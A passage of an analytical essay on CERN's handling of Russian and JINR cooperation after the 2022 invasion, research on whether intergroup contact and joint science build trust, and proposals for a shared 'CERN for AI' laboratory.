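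Physicists on the experiments had already quarrelled over publications. Papers from the LHC list thousands of authors and the institutes they work for, and some physicists did not want to be listed beside institutes that had endorsed the invasion. In early 2023 the collaborations agreed to keep the Russian and Belarusian authors but leave out the names of their institutes.

Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024), in *A Science4Peace initiative*, called this discrimination because everyone else's institute still appeared. They preferred the approach of Belle II, an experiment in Japan, which stopped listing institutes for all its authors. Other collaborations, including the Daya Bay neutrino experiment, kept listing every institute. Belle II's rule treated all authors alike and avoided advertising any Russian institute, but it also denied credit to every other institute.

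### Why CERN kept its agreement with Dubna

JINR is in Russia, but it is legally an intergovernmental organisation, like CERN, and has its own agreement with CERN. Marsollier gave this as the reason for the exception. The Council had recognised in June 2022 that JINR was not so clearly separate from the Russian state, noting its "close ties" to the government. In 1956 the Soviet Union paid 47% of JINR's budget. By 2023 Russia was paying more than 80%, and 93% of the staff were Russian citizens, according to Hryn'ova's *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026).

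Three more votes would have ended the agreement, regardless of legal status. On 20 June 2024, 13 of the 23 member states voted to end it, short of the 16 needed for a two-thirds majority, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, which first appeared in T-invariant. An earlier attempt in March had also failed, and T-invariant reported that Germany's abstention was decisive. In June many countries abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed the exclusion, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. László Lengyel, a Hungarian member of the Council, said his country's decision was not political and that it only wanted to continue a collaboration that worked well.

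CERN wrote in its official record, *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024), that the Council "decided not to terminate" the agreement. If the reported votes are right, most member states wanted to terminate it. A minority could keep it because the agreement renewed automatically unless two-thirds of member states acted to stop it.

The Council does not publish its votes, but Meduza cites a report in The Geneva Observer that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained in December 2023 on ending cooperation with Russia. That leaves at most 17 states that could have voted for the break, and at least 16 must have done so if the two-thirds rule applied. The outcomes therefore differed because three or four governments that voted to end the agreement with Russia did not vote to end the one with JINR.

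Both sides had campaigned before the vote. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the CERN Council, had also represented it at JINR for most of the years from 1997 to 2022. On 5 June 2024 he warned in The Times that JINR gave Russian spies "a backdoor" to new scientific advances. Eight days later Vladimir Putin went to Dubna with Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council. Putin said that Russia was open to cooperation and was "not hiding anything". He also said that joint work by science and industry was crucial to the country's security, a remark that Ukrainian physicists quoted to their colleagues at CERN as proof of JINR's military role.

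Opponents of the break had hoped that physicists from other Russian institutes could use JINR as a neutral affiliation. The most determined resistance came from Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, a large state research centre that, by his account, employed most of the Russian specialists at CERN. He forbade its staff to take up JINR affiliations, described the idea as a Western scheme to exploit Russian science, and called the physicists' return a "gift".

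JINR's scientists can continue existing work with CERN but cannot begin new joint projects, and Physics Today reported that only people already involved with CERN could take part. These limits prevent a new generation of physicists from replacing the present one. Sasha Glazov, a physicist at the German laboratory DESY who grew up in Dubna, recalled that a joint CERN–JINR summer school had inspired him as a student. The Council suspended all such joint events in March 2022.

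### The missile makers across the river

JINR is on the right bank of the Volga, and Raduga, a design bureau for cruise missiles, is on the left bank with the plant that builds them. Their products include the Kh-101, the type of missile that hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv on 8 July 2024, less than three weeks after the Council's vote.

Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist who works on ATLAS for the French research agency CNRS, has assembled the fullest account of the links between the two banks from JINR's research plans, local histories and sanctions lists. JINR helped to found Dubna State University in 1994, and its scientists teach there. In 2009 JINR hired 30% of the university's graduates and Raduga hired 10%. In August 2021 JINR, Raduga and another company began a joint project to build housing in the town. JINR's plans for 2012 and 2016 named the missile plant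 and Raduga as participants in a computing project. In 2014 JINR reported that it had tested electronic modules in a particle beam at CERN and also at Raduga, where a military representative supervised the work.

Hryn'ova concludes that JINR is "structurally embedded" in a town of arms makers and that contact with CERN helps it support them. JINR's ties to the town are well documented, but the evidence that contact with CERN helps the arms makers is circumstantial, because she doesn't follow any particular technology from CERN into a weapon, and several of her examples date from long before 2022. She also found that at least 80 of JINR's 212 Russian partners were under sanctions. Ukraine had sanctioned 71 of them and the European Union 20, so the count partly reflects Ukraine's broader list. Her best evidence concerns people, since an engineer trained by JINR's scientists can take a job across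 the river. JINR spokesman Evgeniy Bragin told Physics World that nobody from the institute's administration could comment.

Grynyov made the same objection about dual use, meaning research with civilian and military applications. Marsollier answered only in general terms, saying that CERN did peaceful research and that its relations with JINR were now symbolic. But CERN would gain little from keeping symbolic relations, and the objection deserves a fuller answer if the relations are useful.

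### The agreement and the sanctions since 2025

Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, confirmed in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* (2024) that the restrictions of March 2022 would stay in place. The agreement with JINR renewed itself in January 2025 and runs until January 2030, with the next deadline for notice in July 2029. CERN now has 25 members, so a two-thirds majority will take 17 votes.

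By Hryn'ova's count, CERN's database at the end of November 2025 listed 244 JINR researchers and family members with access to its site and 80 researchers with access to its computing systems. Physics World reported in April 2026 that 321 JINR scientists were associated with CERN. Hryn'ova's figures add up to 324, so close to the magazine's figure that it may also include relatives.

Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR on 8 August 2025. In January 2026, *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research*, an entry in OpenSanctions' database of official sanctions lists, showed no sanctions by any other government. The European Union came close in 2025, when it barred its businesses from making new contracts with companies in Dubna's special economic zone. Hryn'ova points out that this does not prevent JINR's scientists from working on projects inside the European Union.

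Poland and the Czech Republic have left JINR, and Slovakia suspended its membership in 2023. JINR has found new partners elsewhere. In 2026 it was a "platinum sponsor" of the main international conference on high-energy physics, held in Brazil, and had a representative on the organising committee. *A Quiet Rehabilitation* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian newspaper ZN.UA, called this a way to launder JINR's reputation and complained that Ukraine's partners had not matched its sanctions.

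### Arguments over the break

Physicists disagreed first about whom the break would punish. Ali and colleagues, including CERN's former adviser John Ellis, wrote for Science4Peace, a forum founded in 2022 by scientists who wanted contacts to continue. They pointed out that many Russian physicists had signed petitions against the war, and that exclusion would deny them data from detectors they had helped build. One of these was the CMS detector, part of which is made from brass shell casings that the Russian navy had in storage.

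Supporters of the break answered that it applied to institutes rather than individual scientists. Hryn'ova said CERN had to decide whether to cooperate with organisations that "support the war and work on military and dual-use projects". The Council did exclude people by affiliation rather than nationality, but this helped only those who could find another employer. A physicist with a family in Protvino, or without an offer from abroad, lost access regardless of their views on the war.

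The two sides also made opposite predictions about how contact with CERN would affect Russia's weapons work. Hryn'ova expects it to give Russian engineers skills they can pass on to missile makers. Glazov fears that young physicists without access to the LHC may turn to work that supports Russia's military aims. Either could happen, and there are no figures on where the returning scientists went. A JINR physicist told T-invariant in 2024 that he knew dozens of colleagues who had left for Germany and the United States but none who had gone to China. He said many of those who could not find a good university post had moved into information technology.

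Science4Peace's most serious argument, made by Ali and colleagues, was that cooperation depends on trusting partners to respect their agreements. They asked whether countries in Asia, Africa and South America would still invest in a laboratory that might exclude them. CERN has not lost members since then. World Nuclear News counted 23 members and 10 associates in 2024, and CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members and 11 associates, including Brazil, Chile and India. But countries that fear exclusion might still join CERN while keeping an alternative. Brazil and India have also recently become partner countries of JINR, which could reflect that fear or simply a wish to work with everyone.

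Hannes Jung, a physicist on the CMS experiment and a founder of Science4Peace, valued the agreement with JINR as a channel of communication. Gerson Sher, a retired American official who spent half a century promoting scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union and its successors, supported the break with Russian institutes but expected relations to resume after the war. He thought scientists should boycott JINR too if Putin was consulting it about the war effort. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, called CERN's decision a precedent for responsible action but regarded JINR's continued presence as a security risk.

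Neither contact nor exclusion seems to have changed Russian policy. CERN had worked with Soviet and Russian institutes for more than six decades when Putin ordered the invasion, and the war continued after the institutes left. Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN signed an open letter against the invasion. Signing took courage, but it does not show that working with CERN influenced their views, because people who choose an international career probably differ from their compatriots to begin with.

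The break was also a poor way to put pressure on Russia if Kovalchuk, whom Putin listens to, really was pleased with it. But Kovalchuk may have been presenting a loss as a gain. The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had called the break "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable".

### Russia's place in the fusion project

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has kept Russia as a partner. The project began at the Geneva summit in November 1985, where Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan called for international cooperation on fusion, an idea that Gorbachev's adviser Yevgeny Velikhov had promoted. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the present agreement in 2006. They contribute mainly by manufacturing parts of the machine.

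Russia still had this role in September 2026, despite the European Union's sanctions. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described a dilemma for the EU, which has made fusion a strategic priority but still relies on Russian expertise and technology.

Russia was an observer at CERN under an agreement that came up for renewal in 2024, but it is a full member of ITER under an agreement that runs for 35 years, so ITER's other members cannot exclude it by declining to renew a short contract. ITER's design also includes Russian parts, and replacing their supplier could delay a reactor that is already years late, whereas CERN only had to find new contributors for a small share of its costs.

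So far ITER bears out Lederman's hope that large shared investments would protect a world laboratory from political quarrels. But the partners may be staying together because they depend on one another, which is not evidence that European officials trust Moscow.

### Why exchanges survived 1968 but not 2022

Soviet tanks entered Prague a year after CERN signed its agreement to work at Serpukhov, but the work continued. The obvious explanation is that CERN needed the Soviet accelerator, then the most powerful in the world. Need also fits the case of ITER, but it does not explain why CERN kept cooperating with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. The LHC was already running by then, and CERN probably needed Russian institutes about as little as it did in 2022. Yet the Council granted JINR observer status in September 2014, and CERN signed a new agreement with Russia in 2019.

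| Country attacked | What happened to cooperation | What the western partners stood to lose | The attacked country's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | CERN continued its work at Serpukhov | Use of the world's most powerful accelerator | Member of JINR, not of CERN |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | CERN extended the exchange in 1983 | Access to a planned Soviet accelerator | None at either laboratory |
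| Ukraine, 2014 | CERN signed a new agreement in 2019 | Money, equipment and expertise | Associate member of CERN from 2016 |
| Ukraine, 2022 (CERN) | CERN ended it, except with JINR | Money, equipment and expertise | Associate member of CERN |
| Ukraine, 2022 (ITER) | Russia remains a member | Parts and expertise built into the design | Not a member of ITER |

Sher's explanation is that the war in Ukraine, unlike the Cold War, is "a hot war". The war's length certainly mattered, because fighting was still going on when the agreement came up for renewal, and in June 2022 the Council had left itself free to reconsider if events in Ukraine changed. But the Council extended the exchange programme in June 1983, while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan.

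Ukraine's standing at CERN fits the dates better. Ukraine had no vote, but its delegate could address the Council and its scientists worked on many of the experiments. Euronews reported that the first measures followed a request from Ukrainian scientists. Czechoslovak physicists had no such position in 1968. Even so, CERN signed the 2019 agreement after Ukraine had become an associate member, when Russia had held Crimea for five years.

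CERN's membership had also changed since 1968, when none of its members belonged to the Soviet bloc. By 2022, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia had joined. Memories of Soviet rule may have led some of these countries to vote for a harder line, but Hungary and Slovakia were reportedly among the countries that abstained in December 2023, and Hungary defended JINR six months later.

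The policy of European governments explains the pattern best. After 1968 they soon resumed pursuing détente. Hryn'ova notes that the United States restricted scientific cooperation with Russia in 2014, but that European countries took the lead in expanding such measures only from 2022. Many western research organisations then froze their links with Russian partners within weeks. Andrei Rostovtsev, a Russian physicist in Science4Peace, said it was common knowledge that CERN's delegates voted as their governments advised. This does not explain why those governments judged 2022 differently. The most likely reasons are the size of the invasion and the threat they saw to their own security.

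Marshak recalled that western physicists had been able to separate the earlier invasions from their relations with Soviet colleagues. Staying out of politics became harder for CERN in March 2022, when the heads of some Russian scientific organisations publicly supported the war. The Council condemned their statements that month, and the experiments removed the Russian institutes' names from their papers the following year.

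## What independent studies find about contact, joint research and politics

Much of the testimony about CERN, Dubna and SESAME comes from people who worked there or promoted them. Researchers with no stake in these laboratories have tested whether contact reduces hostility among soldiers, pupils, factory workers and footballers. Others have counted joint scientific papers before and after political ruptures.

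### Contact between hostile groups

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between two groups reduces prejudice when they have equal status in the situation, share goals, cooperate to reach them, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. He did not think all contact would help, because some could confirm an existing hierarchy.

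Physicists from rival states start with some advantages, since they share a technical language and often a goal. Official support is less certain. The Soviet government, for example, invited foreigners to Dubna but did not let many of its own employees host them at home.

In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies of contact, with about 250,000 participants from 38 countries. They concluded that contact generally reduces prejudice, even without Allport's conditions, and that the improvement extends beyond the people met to their group as a whole. But Paluck, Green and Green (2019) pointed out that only 5% of the 515 studies were experiments. Most were surveys, which have the same selection problem as comparing a laboratory's visitors with people who never applied.

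Paluck and her co-authors found 27 experiments that assigned people to contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day later. The average effect was almost as large as Pettigrew and Tropp's, but the bigger studies tended to find smaller effects, which often means that researchers have left disappointing results unpublished. None of the experiments on contact between races included people over 25. The only experiment in Israel brought Jewish and Arab secondary-school pupils together for six monthly meetings and a trip to an amusement park, so it is weak evidence about mid-career physicists.

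To address the problem of unpublished results, Lowe (2024), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, used only experiments whose researchers had registered their main outcomes in advance. Across these experiments, which covered 35,391 people in 20 countries, the average effect of contact was almost zero.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations | Tolerance of an average person after contact |
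|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | Higher than 67% of people without contact |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 experiments | 0.39 | Higher than 65% |
| Lowe | 34 pre-registered experiments | About 0.05 | Higher than 52% |

The last column assumes that attitudes follow a bell curve, so the average person without contact is more tolerant than 50% of others without contact. Results also vary between places, and Lowe expects about a quarter of future contact programmes to make relations slightly worse.

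The average combines effects that differ in a way that matters for laboratories. Lowe estimated an effect of about 0.16, with a wide margin of error, on participants' behaviour and attitudes towards people they had met, and about 0.03 on their attitudes towards the rest of the group.

### A football league in Iraq

Salma Mousa's experiment in northern Iraq shows this difference. The Islamic State had driven many Christians from their homes, and distrust of Muslims was high afterwards. According to Nature Asia, Mousa used four two-month football leagues and randomly assigned displaced Christians to all-Christian teams or to teams with three Muslim players. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Inter-Religious Soccer Leagues on Social Cohesion in Post-ISIS Iraq* reports 607 Christians and 70 Muslims in 51 teams. Because everyone played football, the comparison isolates the effect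 of having Muslim teammates.

Mousa's *Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* found that, six months after the season, Christians from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims than Christians from the other teams. They were also more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award. The votes show that their goodwill extended to Muslims they had not played alongside.

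It did not clearly extend further. Mousa found no substantial effect on whether the players visited a restaurant in Muslim-dominated Mosul or attended a mixed social event. Lowe adds that there was no detectable effect on donations to a mixed charity.

By analogy, an Iranian who has worked well with one Israeli physicist at SESAME might readily work with another and still think no better of Israel. Sharing a profession could make this more likely, because scientists may get on as fellow specialists, and a good experience would then improve their opinion of specialists rather than of the other nation. They may also start with less prejudice, as with Semën Gorfman, who had Iranian colleagues before he visited SESAME.

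The effect of contact also depends on the kind of work. Lowe describes an experiment in which Ghosh randomly assigned Hindus at a factory in West Bengal to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. The mixed teams produced less on tasks that needed continuous coordination, but mixing tended to improve Hindus' attitudes towards Muslims only on those tasks. If the same is true of scientists, running a detector together at CERN should build more trust than taking turns at SESAME's light source.

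### American and Chinese scientists since 2018

Experiments on contact measure what participants think and do, so they cannot show whether contact changes how governments treat each other. Studies of joint publications are more relevant to that question because they cover whole countries over many years.

Since 2018 the US government has investigated foreign influence on American research, especially from China. The Department of Justice ran the China Initiative against suspected economic espionage, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of the country's medical research, began their own investigations. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that the NIH investigations reduced the productivity of American scientists.

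Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, found that the number of joint papers by American and Chinese scientists began to fall in 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic. They found no similar drop between the United States and Europe or between China and Europe, although the pandemic disrupted travel there too. They concluded that political tension had more influence than the pandemic.

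*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors came only from other countries. Before 2019 the two groups left research at the same rate. By the end of 2021, 92% of those with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Those with Chinese co-authors also received 17.5% less federal funding a year after 2019, and were more likely to change their research topics.

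Some scientists protected their funding by changing topic, but this did not work in the fields with the highest drop-out rates, which included particle physics. Particle physics is far from military use, which helped governments to share it at CERN, but this no longer seems to protect American physicists with Chinese colleagues.

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reads the Chinese figures differently. The share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell from about 23% in 2018 to 18% in 2025, mainly because Chinese scientists published many more papers among themselves. By Wagner's counts, the number with foreign co-authors rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000. The share also fell most in fields such as psychology and nursing, and least in fields with military uses, such as engineering and computer science, where one would expect the largest fall if security policy were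 driving scientists apart.

These figures combine all of China's partners, however, so they can hide a break with one of them. Scientific American reported that the falling share of papers with American co-authors accounted for most of the overall decline up to 2023. Over a similar period, China's links with the European Union grew stronger, according to Research Information's *China “reshaping global research networks”*. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* found that joint American and Chinese papers had fallen by about 20%, especially in the most sensitive areas of engineering. Chinese engineers could therefore have lost American partners while continuing to work with other foreigners. Wagner is probably right that China's scientists have not withdrawn from the world, but their relations with American scientists did suffer.

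### Russia and Europe since 2022

*Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) examines the international research ties of scholars who stayed in Russia. Western and northern Europe accounted for 40.7% of those ties in 2013, 35.0% in 2021 and 30.0% in 2023. The share was already shrinking before the full-scale invasion, but it fell nearly as much between 2021 and 2023 as in the previous eight years.

The change looks smaller in data from western Europe. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) examines nine of the European Union's older members and finds that their collaboration with Russia was largely stable between 2021 and 2024. The clearest decline was in physics and astronomy papers involving more than two countries, where the collaboration rate fell from 16.9% to 14.8%, while the rate in medicine rose slightly.

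Publication figures are slow to change because papers often appear years after the work behind them. The LHC experiments also stopped naming Russian institutes on their papers in 2023, so databases that assign papers to countries by institute would show a decline in physics even where the same people were still working together.

Countries on very bad terms can also keep publishing many joint papers. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026) finds that in 2024 the 13 countries that joined the European Union from 2004 onwards still had about 2.5 times the expected amount of multilateral collaboration with Russia. These countries include Poland and the Baltic states, which are among Moscow's firmest opponents, but also Hungary. Papers with thousands of authors may account for some of the excess, since one such paper can link dozens of countries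 whose scientists have hardly met.

*Funding, authorship patterns and citation impact of articles funded by Ukrainian agencies* (2025) lists Russia among the ten main foreign co-funders of Ukrainian-funded papers in 2020 and 2021, when Russia had held Crimea for six years. Russia dropped out of the top ten in 2022–2023. The shared funding had no visible effect on Russia's decision to invade.

### Does cooperation lead politics or follow it?

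The studies of China and Russia show that politics affects research cooperation, but they were designed to test only for effects in that direction. They start with a political rupture and measure what happened to research afterward, so they could not detect whether joint research had improved relations before the rupture.

*Democratic governance and international research collaboration* (Whetsell, 2022) covers 170 countries from 2008 to 2017 and reports stronger research ties between countries with similar levels of democracy. Such countries may be on good terms for reasons unrelated to science, so a correlation between joint research and friendly relations would not be enough to show that joint research builds trust.

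Economists use Granger tests to check whether past changes in one series help predict later changes in another, beyond what the second series' own past predicts. *Bilateral Trade and Political Conflict/Cooperation* applies the test in both directions to trade and political relations. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, political conflict helped predict later trade in more types of goods than trade helped predict later conflict. Across 20 pairs of countries, the results depended on the product. Political relations tended to predict later trade in fuels, steel and scientific equipment, while for food and machinery, trade predicted later political relations somewhat more often than the reverse.

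Trade differs from research, and showing that one thing predicts another does not show that it causes it. But trade and research overlap in the sale of equipment to laboratories such as Serpukhov, and political developments usually preceded those sales.

### The dispute over science diplomacy

Carolin Kaltofen, a researcher at University College London, expressed the optimistic theory when she told Times Higher Education that a joint project is "a very sincere vote of trust" between two countries. In Kydd's terms, the project would be a costly signal, which works only if opening a laboratory exposes a state to real harm.

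Critics reply that advocates seldom show such votes of trust changing anything. In July 2026 a speaker at a history of science meeting in Edinburgh presented *Science diplomacy and the improvement of the world order*, which argues that evidence for the optimistic claims "is rarely produced". It reviews the literature on six cases:

- the Pugwash conferences
- Soviet–American trials of polio vaccine
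- the docking of an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft in 1975
- scientific exchanges between the United States and Cuba
- SESAME
- research on a North Korean volcano with foreign scientists

The review provisionally concludes that politics influences scientific cooperation much more than cooperation influences politics. It also accepts that open channels between opponents are useful to diplomats, and that science can provide one. These conclusions depend on the quality of the studies reviewed. Rungius and her colleagues could not assess SESAME's effect on peace at all.

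Olšáková and Robinson, writing for the London School of Economics in May 2022, rejected two "myths": that science diplomacy is an old idea, and that science is a synonym for peace. They traced the term to the US State Department around 2000 and said that advocates later applied it to the Cold War. They also argued that governments use science to serve national interests, and thought the war in Ukraine had discredited the promise that science would remain a channel when others closed. In 2017–2019, 24% of Russian scientific papers had foreign co-authors, most often from the United States and Germany, so scientists had plenty of existing contacts to draw on. However, Olšáková and Robinson were writing three months into the war, which was early to judge, and they might not have known about a confidential channel.

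The Royal Society and the AAAS accepted part of the criticism in 2025. They wrote that Cold War precedents were less relevant to today's "hot wars", and that leading scientific nations may not share the same research values, which their 2010 report had called universal. They still made building trust a key theme. Their evidence came mainly from meetings in London, Denver, Kigali, Kyoto and Budapest and from a special issue of a journal. Consulting practitioners is a sensible way to find out what they need, but it cannot establish whether their work succeeded.

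A related weakness is that much of the research comes from places whose governments promote science diplomacy, though this does not make the findings wrong. Rüland, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Science diplomacy*, used a language model and then manual checks to narrow 811 publications to 250 that concerned science diplomacy in an identifiable place. Authors in Europe and the United States wrote most of them. European countries and the European Union were the largest funders, and the leading contributors often studied their own country's policy. The study maps who writes about the subject and where, but does not assess whether science diplomacy works.

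### Testing the claim that the effects are slow

Defenders of science diplomacy have also lowered their expectations. In *Scientific diplomacy keeps reason alight in dark times*, Gluckman, Quirion and colleagues called scientific cooperation "crucial" to relations between Cold War opponents and wanted to strengthen it during the war in Ukraine. Peter Gluckman is president of the International Science Council and was science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister. By April 2026, he was warning in *Science diplomacy* that science diplomacy efforts must generally start from national interests or they "will likely fail", though he still named reducing tensions as a long-term goal.

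In *Rewiring science diplomacy*, an editorial in Science, Gluckman and Turekian maintain that the older, hopeful model of science diplomacy "built trust". In a passage quoted by the blog Living on the Real World, they say it builds "empathy and long-term trust". If trust grows slowly and spreads widely, a study that looks for a treaty or a vote soon after a joint project will miss it. This is a fair criticism of studies that cover only a few years.

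But slow effects can still be measured. *Science diplomacy and the formation of an epistemic community* (2026) found a delay between diplomats' adoption of a theme and scientists' response to it, although this effect was on a research community rather than on relations between states. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) gives annual scores for relations between states, which show the collapse in relations between Greece and Turkey after the 1974 invasion of Cyprus and even their brief improvement after the earthquakes of 1999. Researchers could compare pairs of countries with similar past relations, trade and political systems, and check whether those with more joint research were on better terms ten or twenty years later.

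The experiments on contact give little reason to expect that small effects will grow on their own. In one study that Lowe describes, Norwegian army recruits shared rooms for eight weeks. Men who lived with women held more egalitarian views at the end, but the difference had disappeared six months later. In Mexico, supporters of rival parties worked together on a short task. Tolerance rose at first in every version of the task, but it lasted only when both partners' answers had counted equally. Some effects do last, since Mousa's footballers kept training together for at least six months, but this does not show that effects gradually spread to people who never took part.

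CERN's relations with Moscow are the longest test of whether shared laboratories build trust between rival states. If trust accumulates, it should have been near its peak in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody can test the claim that relations would have been worse without CERN, so it is not evidence that the laboratory built trust.

Averages over many countries could obscure rare but important cases. Yevgeny Velikhov's contacts with American scientists helped bring foreign seismometers to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, but his role would not be visible in an annual score of relations between Washington and Moscow. Anyone who uses such cases to argue that shared laboratories build trust is claiming that particular people persuaded particular officials, and there should be evidence of that influence.

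## Proposals for a shared AI laboratory that cite these precedents

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017. Politicians and researchers have since used the label for very different plans. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it. According to GCSP, a security policy centre also in Geneva, it is still unclear who should belong to such a body and whether it should train the most advanced models, build socially useful applications or do basic research on safety.

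The record of CERN, Dubna and SESAME with rival states is relevant to a proposal only if the proposed laboratory's members would include rival states. A laboratory shared by allies such as Belgium and Canada could do excellent research without easing any conflict.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published by Lawfare, want the United States and China to run a laboratory together. Mesot, in *These three GenAI collaborations show the power of science diplomacy*, credits CERN and SESAME with building trust between nations and presents some AI projects at ETH Zurich in the same spirit. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a plan for Europe and its close allies. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would begin with the United States and its allies and bring in China later.

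| Proposal | Who would join | What they would share | Expected source of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib | The United States and China | Researchers, funding, computing power and models | Each country knows it has the best model because it co-owns the laboratory that makes it |
| Mesot | ETH Zurich with European institutes, companies, the Red Cross and the United Nations | Research skills | Scientists keep talking when politicians cannot |
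| Brundage | The United States and allies, eventually every country | Work on security, then safety research, then computing power and models | Openness, outside testing and commitments that grow step by step |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Computing power, researchers and models, according to each partner's clearance | Full members are already trusted allies; the public can check the institution's work |

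### A laboratory for two rivals

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, warn that a race to build advanced AI could lead to war. If the technology brings overwhelming military power, the country that comes second may be at the winner's mercy, so a country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack early. Goldstein and Salib think disarmament suits AI badly because the same models serve military and civilian purposes. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but a state that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth.

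If rival countries agreed to share their AI models, neither government would have reason to believe the other, since each could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. If they did trust each other, the leading country could end the race by giving its rival its best model, because software costs almost nothing to copy.

The joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem. It would merge a leading company from each country (the suggested pair is OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek). Both governments would put their AI investments into it until it had the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. Each country would get its own version of the model and roughly half the computing power for running it. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, both countries would know that they were at the frontier.

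This plan requires little goodwill. Each side would cooperate because it wanted the next model, and that motive might make each side trustworthy in Hardin's sense but not in Baier's. Goldstein and Salib do not mention CERN, Dubna or SESAME. They end with the Geneva summit of 1985, where Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries could unite against an alien invasion. ITER, the fusion project that began at the same summit, would have been a closer precedent.

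Secret development remains a problem even with a joint laboratory. Suppose the laboratory's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, and each country takes a copy home. A secret national team starts from 100, adds an idea that its researchers have kept to themselves, and reaches 105. The joint laboratory's model is then no longer the best in the world, and the other country doesn't know. The secret team could even run the shared model on its country's half of the computing power to help with its research.

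Goldstein and Salib could reply that a laboratory with most of the talent and money would soon overtake any secret team. That is plausible if the governments have held little back, but each would need to know how much the other had held back. The joint laboratory would therefore need inspection almost as much as an arms treaty does.

Joël Mesot, a physicist and the president of ETH Zurich, gives CERN and SESAME a larger role. He calls CERN "neutral ground in a time of political polarization" and says that researchers from Israel, Palestine and Iran work together at SESAME, although most of its users seem to come in separate national teams. His AI examples are much less contentious:

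- ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL, a Bulgarian institute and a Swiss company turned the European Union's AI Act into technical requirements that they can measure.
- A project with the Red Cross will examine whether machine learning can improve forecasts of the medical supplies needed in war zones.
- Researchers are working with the United Nations on a model that predicts outbreaks of conflict, to help peacekeepers.

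These projects may be valuable, but none joins rival states, so their success would not show that AI research builds trust between enemies. Mesot does not propose a laboratory that would show this.

### A laboratory for allies

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a shared laboratory to help Europe catch up in AI. It estimates that the laboratory would need 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years. Representatives of the member countries would set its strategy, while its managers and researchers would have wide freedom in their daily work.

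Trust is a central theme of the plan, mostly in the sense that the authors want AI systems that hospitals and manufacturers can rely on and an institution whose work the public can verify. They also hope that cooperation will build confidence among the partners, and the main quarrel they want to ease is the one between Britain and the European Union after Brexit.

One plan for a European AI institution is designed to keep sensitive technology away from geopolitical competitors. Only trusted allies could become full members, and partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. Even a company from a full member country could lose access if it had worrying ties to a government the members did not trust. The plan compares these tiers with CERN's full members, associates and observers. But CERN publishes its results, so observers can read the same papers as members, whereas the European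 institution would use its tiers to keep its most sensitive models from outsiders.

CERN is a better precedent for the plan than Dubna or SESAME because it got friendly governments to pay for machines that few could afford alone. The plan does not depend on trust between rivals, so the failures at Dubna and SESAME don't count against it.

### Allies first, China later

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, hopes that every country will eventually join his project. He would like the United States to lead it from the start. Other early members would include its Five Eyes intelligence partners, as well as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are important to chip production. He writes that the question of China "can't be postponed for too long", because of China's strength in AI and Taiwan's role in making chips.

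The members would first develop secure chips and data centres, so that nobody could steal what they built. They would then work on safety and agree on a plan for developing much more capable systems. They would build these systems together only after that, and finally distribute the benefits around the world. Brundage expects some overlap between these stages.

He admits that trust between the United States and China is very low or absent, and suggests several ways to start without it. The project would be open about most of its work and protect whistleblowers. Specialists would regularly attack its defences to find weaknesses. Members would increase their commitments in turns. For example, one company might contribute 1% of its computing power, another would match it, and the first would then raise its contribution to 3%. Some promises would take effect only once enough others had joined.

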